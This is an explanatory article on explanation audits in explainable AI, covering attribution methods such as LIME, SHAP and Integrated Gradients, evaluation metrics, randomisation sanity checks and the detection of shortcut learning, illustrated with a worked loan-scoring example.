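# Explanation audits as pre-deployment checks for explainable AI

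## What an explanation audit measures

An explanation audit is a planned set of tests on the explanations that accompany a machine-learning model's predictions. A developer or reviewer usually runs it before the model is deployed. It checks whether the explanations reflect what the model computes, whether they stay stable under changes that shouldn't matter, and whether people can understand them.

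Explanation audits belong to explainable AI, the field concerned with showing people why a model gives its output. Anyone can follow a short decision tree or a points-based risk score by reading it, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) classes such models as intrinsic explanations. A deep neural network with millions of parameters can't be read this way, so researchers turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines the finished model and produces an account of its behaviour. In *Position*, a conference paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where feasible, but concede that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for many modern systems.

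Such a method is called an explainer. Explainers most commonly produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. In an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the attribution is a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners; 24 had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 different techniques.

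### Four common explainers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses its coefficients as the attribution.

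*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and measures how much each one shifts the expected prediction. The shift depends on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all orders. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the prediction for that input and the average prediction.

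*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which needs a model with gradients and a baseline input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. For each feature, the method averages the gradient of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value from baseline to input. The resulting contributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

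Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image by passing small filters across it. The method, described in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), takes the grids of filter responses in the last convolutional layer and weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for one widely used network.

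### Faults in the model and faults in the explainer

People inspect explanations before deployment for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. When the researchers removed many of the misleading features and retrained it, its accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%, although its accuracy on the held-out posts fell to 88.6%.

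In another experiment the same researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

These explanations helped because they were right about the model. Checking whether explanations are right is the other purpose, and the main task of an explanation audit. Faults in the model and faults in the explanation are hard to tell apart by eye. Suppose a network labels a picture "bird" and the heat map covers the background. The network may rely on the background, as the heat map shows, or it may rely on the bird, in which case the heat map is wrong. A heat map on the bird is not much more reliable,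 since a flawed model and a flawed explainer can together produce one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) describes the four combinations of sound or flawed model and sound or flawed explainer. A viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

### The properties and their formulas

Audits therefore measure properties of the explanation. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the input, and aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The formulas for faithfulness, stability and complexity follow *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020).

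**Faithfulness** is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The usual test is ablation, which means removing features or replacing them with a baseline value and watching the prediction. If the attribution is faithful, replacing features with a large total attribution should move the prediction a lot. Bhatt and colleagues draw many random subsets S of the features, all of one size, and compute across those subsets

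faithfulness = corr( Σ aᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

A score of 1 means that the two quantities rise and fall together in a perfectly linear relationship. A model with many features has too many subsets to test them all, so in practice the score is an estimate.

**Stability** is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. A claim of stability means little until one knows what that something was: the input, the random seed or the training run. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a new seed can change the attribution of an unchanged input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty. For small noise in the input the formula is

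average sensitivity = average of D( a(x), a(z) ) over inputs z close to x

where D is a distance between two attributions. Low sensitivity means high stability. Bhatt and colleagues count only those neighbours z for which the model gives the same output as for x. They also define a version that takes the maximum instead of the average. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that a few isolated points can decide the maximum, whereas random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average. The maximum is the better choice for an auditor worried about an adversary who goes looking for the worst case. Subhash and colleagues also separate the sensitivity of the explanation from that of the model. Where the model itself reacts sharply to small changes, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too, and so faithfulness and stability can conflict.

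**Complexity** is how much a reader must take in. Let pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ| be the share of feature i in the whole attribution. Then

complexity = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the attribution. It is zero when one feature has the entire share and reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features have equal shares. A cruder measure is the number of features used. Both measures can mislead, because an explanation that names a single wrong feature is as simple as one that names the right one. Averaging explanations, a natural way to resolve disagreement between explainers, can also increase complexity. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two attributions, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with complexity 0, whose average (−0.5, 0.5) has the highest complexity possible for two features.

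**Agreement** is how similar the explanations of different explainers, or of different models, are for the same input. Let A and B be the sets of the k features with the largest absolute attributions in two explanations. Their Jaccard overlap is

agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. Krishna and colleagues, who named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), used related measures that also compare the order and the sign of the top features. The choice of k matters, since overlap is always complete once k covers every feature.

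High agreement between explainers is weak evidence of quality, because two explainers can share an error. A developer can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets developers adjust how much explainers disagree about a model.

**Plausibility** is how well an explanation matches what a human expert would point to. A common measure is the share of a saliency map that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A faithful explanation can be implausible. In the wolf example, the explanation correctly showed that the classifier relied on the snow, which an expert wouldn't use to recognise a wolf. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that tests against human annotations give low scores to truthful explanations of implausible models.

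### A loan model worked by hand

Take a lender that scores applicants with a linear model:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, debt is the percentage of income that goes to repayments, and years is the time in the current job. The lender approves scores of 58 or more. The average applicant has an income of 40, debt of 30 and 5 years in the job, and scores 50 + 20 − 24 + 10 = 56. One applicant has an income of 60, debt of 40 and 6 years in the job, and scores 50 + 30 − 32 + 12 = 60.

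Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 0.5 × 20 = +10 |
| Debt | −0.8 | 40 | 30 | −0.8 × 10 = −8 |
| Years | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 × 1 = +2 |

The three numbers add up to 4, the gap between 60 and the average score of 56. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept, here 50, as the starting value; that holds only when every feature averages zero.)

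*Ablation.* Setting debt to its average of 30 gives a score of 50 + 30 − 24 + 12 = 68. The change, 60 − 68 = −8, equals debt's attribution. The changes for income (60 − 50 = 10) and years (60 − 58 = 2) also equal their attributions, so the correlation between attributions and changes is 1. An explainer that assigned the same three numbers to the wrong features, with 2 for income, 10 for debt and −8 for years, would have a correlation of −0.5.

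In the perturbation check, income rises from 60 to 61. The score moves to 60.5, the lender still approves, and the attribution becomes (10.5, −8, 2), a distance of 0.5 from the original. Lowering income to 59 also gives a distance of 0.5, so the average sensitivity over these two neighbours is 0.5, or about 4% of the length of the original attribution vector (√168 ≈ 13).

The three features have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the complexity is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The explanation is fairly complex by this measure, although three numbers are easy to take in.

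Measuring agreement requires a second explanation. Integrated Gradients with the average applicant as baseline gives the same numbers as SHAP. With a baseline of zero for every feature, it gives 0.5 × 60 = 30 for income, −0.8 × 40 = −32 for debt and 2 × 6 = 12 for years. Debt now ranks above income, so the overlap of the top single feature is 0, while the overlap of the top two is 1. Both explanations are correct, because income matters most in a comparison with the average applicant and debt matters most in a comparison with an imaginary applicant who has no income, no debt and no job history. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between explainers to differences of this kind, and much less to differences in quality.

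The baseline affects the faithfulness score too. If the auditor ablates features by setting them to their averages, the zero-baseline attribution scores 0.985 and the SHAP attribution scores 1. If the auditor sets them to zero instead, the zero-baseline attribution scores 1 and the SHAP attribution scores 0.985. An audit report is therefore incomplete if it gives a faithfulness score without the baseline.

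A linear model is also the easiest case. Sundararajan and colleagues note that ablating a feature in such a model causes no strange interactions. With a deep network, an image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty explainer.

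### Many metrics and no answer key

An accuracy test compares predictions with known answers. Explanations usually have no known answers to be compared with, and *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) identifies this as the root of the difficulty in measuring faithfulness. Even complete knowledge of the model may not be enough to determine which explanation is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the first input, because that input sets the minimum all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley rule attributes half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Both attributions sum to the full increase, and Sundararajan and colleagues,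 who invented Integrated Gradients, call a preference for one over the other somewhat subjective.

Audits therefore combine several partial tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that no single test captures all of faithfulness, so an explainer can pass one and fail another. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics, varying their settings within reason, and comparing the results with those for naïve or random explanations. The comparison matters because few metrics have a threshold for "good". The sensitivity of 0.5 in the loan example, for instance, can't be judged a pass or a fail without another figure to compare it with.

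Auditors have many metrics to choose from. In a search that ended in January 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues screened 866 papers in full and kept 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant of one. They sorted the more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Of these groups, 18 directly address faithfulness and 12 plausibility, while only two address whether repeated runs give the same explanation. The large number for faithfulness partly reflects a lack of consensus, since the reviewers found no universally accepted way to measure it.

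Software has made the metrics easier to run. Hedström and colleagues built *Quantus* (2023), an open-source Python toolkit for evaluating explanations of neural networks. According to its project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it has more than 35 metrics in six categories. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists the categories as faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics.

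The names are a problem in themselves. Subhash and colleagues found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity; what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. The works already mentioned differ among themselves:

| Property | Bhatt and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | *Quantus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
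| Faithfulness | faithfulness | faithfulness, fidelity | fidelity | faithfulness |
| Stability | low sensitivity | robustness, sensitivity | continuity (changed input), consistency (repeated runs) | robustness |
| Complexity | complexity | complexity, compactness | parsimony | complexity |

Two audits that both report "robustness" may thus have measured different things, and a reader has to check each audit's formula to find out.

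### Sanity checks

Many people who use explainers do something simpler. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of the 34 respondents relied on sanity checks and 12 used quantitative metrics (they could choose more than one answer). Fifteen said that one difficulty in their work was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

A sanity check is a minimal test that any acceptable explanation must pass. Completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as a sanity check, requires the SHAP attribution in the loan example to add up to 4. If it added up to 7, something would be wrong, perhaps a programming error or a mistaken baseline, and the auditor could stop there. The auditor learns much less from a sum of 4, because the shuffled attribution, which gave debt +10 and a steady job −8, also adds up to 4, as do infinitely many other sets of three numbers. Randomisation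 tests, which scramble a model or its training data to see whether the explanations change, are limited in the same way. They can expose a fault, but most faults are still possible after a pass.

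## Randomising the model and the explanation

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests for explanations. Researchers had often chosen explainers for images by how convincing the heat maps looked. With these tests, they instead undo what the network has learned and check whether the heat map changes.

### The parameter test

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the network has learned. To run the parameter test, an auditor computes a saliency map for an image, replaces the parameters with random numbers, and computes the map again. If the two maps are very similar, they don't depend on what the network learned, so nobody can use them to find faults in the network.

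Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters in several ways. Full re-initialisation replaces all of them at once. Cascading randomisation replaces them layer by layer, from the output layer down towards the image, and produces a new map after each step. Independent randomisation replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on. Their largest network, Inception v3, was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the cascade through it took 17 steps. They also tested small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

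They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. They computed Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, once on signed attributions and once on their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The last measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Whether an auditor keeps the signs of the attributions can decide the result. Suppose the auditor replaces the loan model's weights, 0.5, −0.8 and 2, with the random values −0.4, 0.5 and 3. The applicant's income is 20 above the average, the debt 10 above and the years in the job 1 above, so the SHAP attribution changes from (+10, −8, +2) to (−8, +5, +3). If the features are ranked by signed value, their order reverses and the rank correlation is −1. If they are ranked by absolute value, the order remains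 income, debt, years, and the correlation is +1. Income stays first mainly because this applicant's income is so far from the average, but an auditor who ignored the signs would wrongly conclude that the explanation didn't depend on the weights.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with Integrated Gradients and with a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the class score. For Inception v3, the rank correlation computed on signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. It stayed high when computed on absolute values, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several more steps of randomisation.

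Other explainers gave clearer results. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The maps from these two methods showed no change however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure, however. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

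### The label test

In the label test, the auditor shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a second network of the same design on the shuffled data, and compares the two networks' maps for the same test images. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, which a network can reach only by memorising, and the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation of a diagnosis stayed the same after someone had assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, an auditor could not learn from it how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

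The plain gradient again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients changed mainly in sign and kept the digit's shape, so an analyst could easily mistake the map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. The label test takes more computation than the parameter test because it requires a second round of training.

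### Why an edge detector looks convincing

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model or training data, so it can't explain any prediction. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, above all those of guided backpropagation. The resemblance misleads viewers because they expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline. A map that traces the outline therefore scores well on plausibility whatever the network is doing.

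A small network shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, discards the negative responses and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive response. The pattern of positive responses is the same across a uniform area, so the gradient is too. The pattern differs at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave similarly.

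Integrated Gradients has another source of edges because it multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between image and baseline. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that leaving out this multiplication nearly halved the SSIM between the original map and the map for an Inception network with random parameters. They recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplier. Without it, the method loses completeness.

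Unlike on images, both versions of Integrated Gradients changed on text as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer of the model, a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. BERT represents each word or word fragment by a long list of numbers, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions for those numbers. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, which removes most of the multiplier's influence. Test results for an explainer on image models therefore don't carry over to text.

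### The choice of task and model

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the failures may come from the test images. An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so even a perfect explainer may produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one, both highlighting the digit. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the auditor uses to test the explainer.

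They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere that a random network would not single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. It reached about 77%.

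In all three, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the photographs, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. The evidence is a set of example maps that readers compare by eye, which is a weakness given what Adebayo and colleagues found about visual inspection. But Yona and Greenfeld knew which part of the picture determined the label, so they could check the maps against it. They don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, but they conclude that the parameter test may be too weak to distinguish between explainers, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it on these tasks.

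Test results also depend on the model being explained. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored how much the maps changed after full randomisation, using visual criteria such as texture and artefacts. All four explainers scored 7 on one detector, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on another, SSD. On the third, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. The results differ between detectors partly because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at components called ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are practically the same on that detector. With only 15 images and scores assigned by eye, the numbers are rough, but they are a good reason to test an explainer on the model that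 will be deployed rather than rely on the explainer's published record.

### Noise, layer order and two repairs

Many researchers used the parameter test to rank explainers, assuming that the more a map changes, the better the explainer. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared such rankings with an ablation test, which replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in the ablation test, though it had ranked below both in the parameter test.

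They trace the conflict to two causes. One is noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If an explainer returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the whole factor. The two maps would count as very different, and a worthless explainer would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the test favours explainers that rely on them.

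The other cause is the order of randomisation. A cascade that starts at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no later layer can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the water blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate the output after the upper layers have been randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer in a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. The class scores still correlated with the original ones, and the explanation barely changed. A faithful explainer's maps should therefore stay somewhat similar, and an explainer whose maps change more may only be noisier. Binder and colleagues conclude that auditors should use the test as a yes-or-no check and never to rank explainers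 that pass it. They also concede that their ablation test is imperfect because it gives the network unnatural pictures.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise in the maps. Gradient-based explainers then did worse, and the largest gap between explainers narrowed a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

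Efficient MPRT doesn't compare maps at all. It randomises the whole network once and computes

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here measures how evenly the attribution values spread over the bins of a histogram, unlike the entropy of shares that Bhatt and colleagues use for complexity. A random network has nothing to explain, so a faithful explainer should give it a more disordered map than a trained one, and the score should be positive. Guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient on this score. A purely random attribution scores low, as it should, but Grad-CAM and two other explainers scored slightly lower in some settings.

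Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each test's results stayed steady under trivial disturbances and changed under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of network, data and explainers, the original test never ranked first. No version scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability.

The explanations from every explainer in their study, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree after randomisation, so the yes-or-no test eliminated none of them. Six years earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had found no change in guided backpropagation's maps. The parameter test still stands as a pass-or-fail check, and its critics all accept that an explanation should depend on the model. But whether an explainer passes depends on the order in which the layers are randomised and how similarity is measured.

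### Turning the test on the metrics

The same idea applies to the metrics used to evaluate explanations. If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, its score should drop when someone degrades the explanation. Tomsett and colleagues checked faithfulness metrics and, as Padmanabhan and colleagues report, concluded that the metrics were unreliable.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example of the inconsistency. A network classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and four explainers assigned attributions to the sentence's words. One faithfulness metric ranked LIME's explanation first and ranked a method that measures each word's importance by leaving it out last. Another metric reversed these two positions.

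To decide which metric to trust, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P( metric prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v )

Estimating it requires pairs in which the better explanation is already known, and nobody has such pairs for a deep network. Chan and colleagues instead paired explanations from real explainers with random numbers, assuming that an explainer that examines the model almost always beats one that doesn't. They show that if this assumption fails with probability ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three text collections and two types of network, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). The percentages in the table are averages over the three collections.

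| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | fall in the predicted class's probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | fall in that probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | correlation of attributions with the probability as words return one by one | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
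| Correlation | match between each word's attribution and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of words | share of words to remove before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word | whether the class changes without the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The very low figures in the last row come mostly from ties. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same score. The results for the leading metrics are more worrying. Even the best metric did not rate a real explanation above random numbers in about a quarter of the pairs, and telling two serious explanations apart should be harder.

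### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed a new metric and applied a test of this kind to it and five older ones. Their metric is based on the idea that anyone who knows how each feature affects a model should be able to predict the model's output. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, showing the effect of each value of that feature. For a new case, they read the effects off the curves, add them to an average level, and compare the total with the model's prediction. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the totals reproduce on data the explainer has not seen. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the totals predict worse than always guessing the average.

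In the loan example, the SHAP curves are 0.5 × (income − 40), −0.8 × (debt − 30) and 2 × (years − 5). An applicant with an income of 50, debt of 20 and 4 years in the job gets 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 points above the average score of 56. The total of 67 equals the model's output, so R² is 1.

Selbæk and Hammer applied the metric to SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE). PDP and ALE produce curves directly. A PDP shows the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every record, while ALE adds up the changes in the prediction across narrow intervals of the feature. SHAP and LIME give separate numbers for each record, so the researchers sorted the records into 20 bins by feature value and averaged the attributions in each bin. They used four families of model and 22 tabular datasets, 13 real and 9 synthetic.

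They also warn against a shortcut for SHAP that predicts a new case from the total attributions of similar cases. By completeness, those totals depend only on the model's predictions. Made-up attributions with the same totals would get the same score, so the metric would not measure the explanation.

The study consists of six experiments.

To test whether the scores respond to the content of an explanation, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. SHAP's average R² fell from 0.80 to −0.42 and PDP's from 0.70 to −0.65. When they gradually added noise instead, the scores of all four explainers fell steadily.

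When features are independent, adding up the PDP curves provably summarises a model as well as any sum of one-feature curves can. Whatever the sum misses comes from interactions. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, both PDP curves are flat, and no other one-feature curves would do better. Refitting the PDP curves by rescaling them to match the model should therefore bring no gain when features are independent. On synthetic data with independent features, the gain was within 0.4% of zero for three model families and slightly negative for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85 between features, it ranged from 4% to 59%, so a large gain is a warning that the features depend on each other.

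SHAP and LIME might have benefited from the averaging in bins. As a control, the researchers averaged the model's own predictions in the same way, without attributions, and allowed rescaling throughout. The control reached 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. These gaps are small, and the gap between the control and ALE was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

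*Comparison of explainers.* On the real datasets, without rescaling, SHAP scored 0.096 higher than PDP and 0.085 higher than ALE, and LIME scored lowest. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat, and rescaling raised its score from 0.54 to 0.76. On synthetic data with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than PDP, as the proof implies. The ranking on the real datasets therefore doesn't justify recommending SHAP in general.

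The fifth experiment compared the new metric's rankings of the four explainers with those from the five established metrics, using the same model and data. The new metric's rankings agreed moderately with those from Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation (0.45) and from infidelity (0.43), which measures how well the attribution predicts the model's response to small random changes in the input. They had almost no relation to the rankings from complexity, sparseness (how far the attribution concentrates on a few features) or maximum sensitivity to small changes in the input.

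In the last experiment, Selbæk and Hammer degraded explanations step by step with noise and counted how often each metric preferred the intact version. They set the noise levels as multiples of each curve's own variation. A metric that chose at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
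| Induced predictor (new) | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The new metric was no better than faithfulness correlation, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. Infidelity detected noise but usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score, probably because it responds mainly to the size of the attributions. Complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation the better score about two times in three. Noise tends to inflate the attribution of one feature or another, which makes the explanation look simpler. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so this is not a defect, but an auditor who averages them with faithfulness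 scores may end up favouring damaged explanations.

The high score for maximum sensitivity should also be treated with caution. Noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged, and a jagged curve is unstable under small changes in the input. A smooth curve that sloped the wrong way would be stable, but the experiment didn't include that kind of damage. The damage it did include also suited the new metric, which is calculated directly from the curves. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that corrupting the attributions before the averaging might have produced a different order. Because the new metric only adds up one-feature curves, describing interactions can't improve an explainer's score.

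### The claim a pass supports

Developers can modify an explainer until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a change to gradient × input and a related method so that both account for the gradients for all possible labels, not only the chosen one. The modified methods pass the randomisation tests, but the paper presents better maps only as a possibility.

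In the loan model, the faulty explainer described earlier passes the parameter test although it is wrong about every feature for both sets of weights. It gives income the contribution of years, debt that of income, and years that of debt. Its attribution is (+2, +10, −8) for the original weights and (+3, −8, +5) for the random ones, which is enough of a change to pass. A pass is evidence that the explanation depends on the model's parameters, but it does not show that the explanation is correct. To test correctness, an auditor needs a model whose reasons are known beforehand, such as one with a deliberately planted defect.

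## Looking for a defect planted in the model

Researchers can corrupt a model's training data in a way that lets them know what its predictions depend on. For example, they might stamp a small mark on every training image of one class, so that a network can learn to rely on the mark instead of the object. After training, they confirm that the network depends on the mark and then check whether its explanations reveal this. An auditor deciding whether to release a model faces much the same problem, but without being told what the defect is.

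A mark of this kind creates a spurious correlation because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. A model that relies on such a mark has learned a shortcut. Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in tint. One hospital supplied 98% of the healthy images, and the other supplied 98% of the cancerous ones. The network scored 99.0% on validation images with the same imbalance but only 55.3%, little better than guessing, on test images without it.

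### Shortcuts that explanations uncovered

In the best-known success, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found that a classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). The pictures came from PASCAL VOC, a competition dataset gathered automatically from the photo site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the tags for many years, although the heat map of a single test image can reveal that a classifier relies on them.

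That works only if the image has a tag, and an auditor who doesn't suspect one may have to look through many heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heat maps for a large set of images and groups the similar ones. Each group may correspond to a different strategy the model uses, and a person then decides whether that strategy is legitimate.

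The "Clever Hans" in their title was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Pfungst showed in 1911 that the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). It had been reading cues in the questioner's posture.

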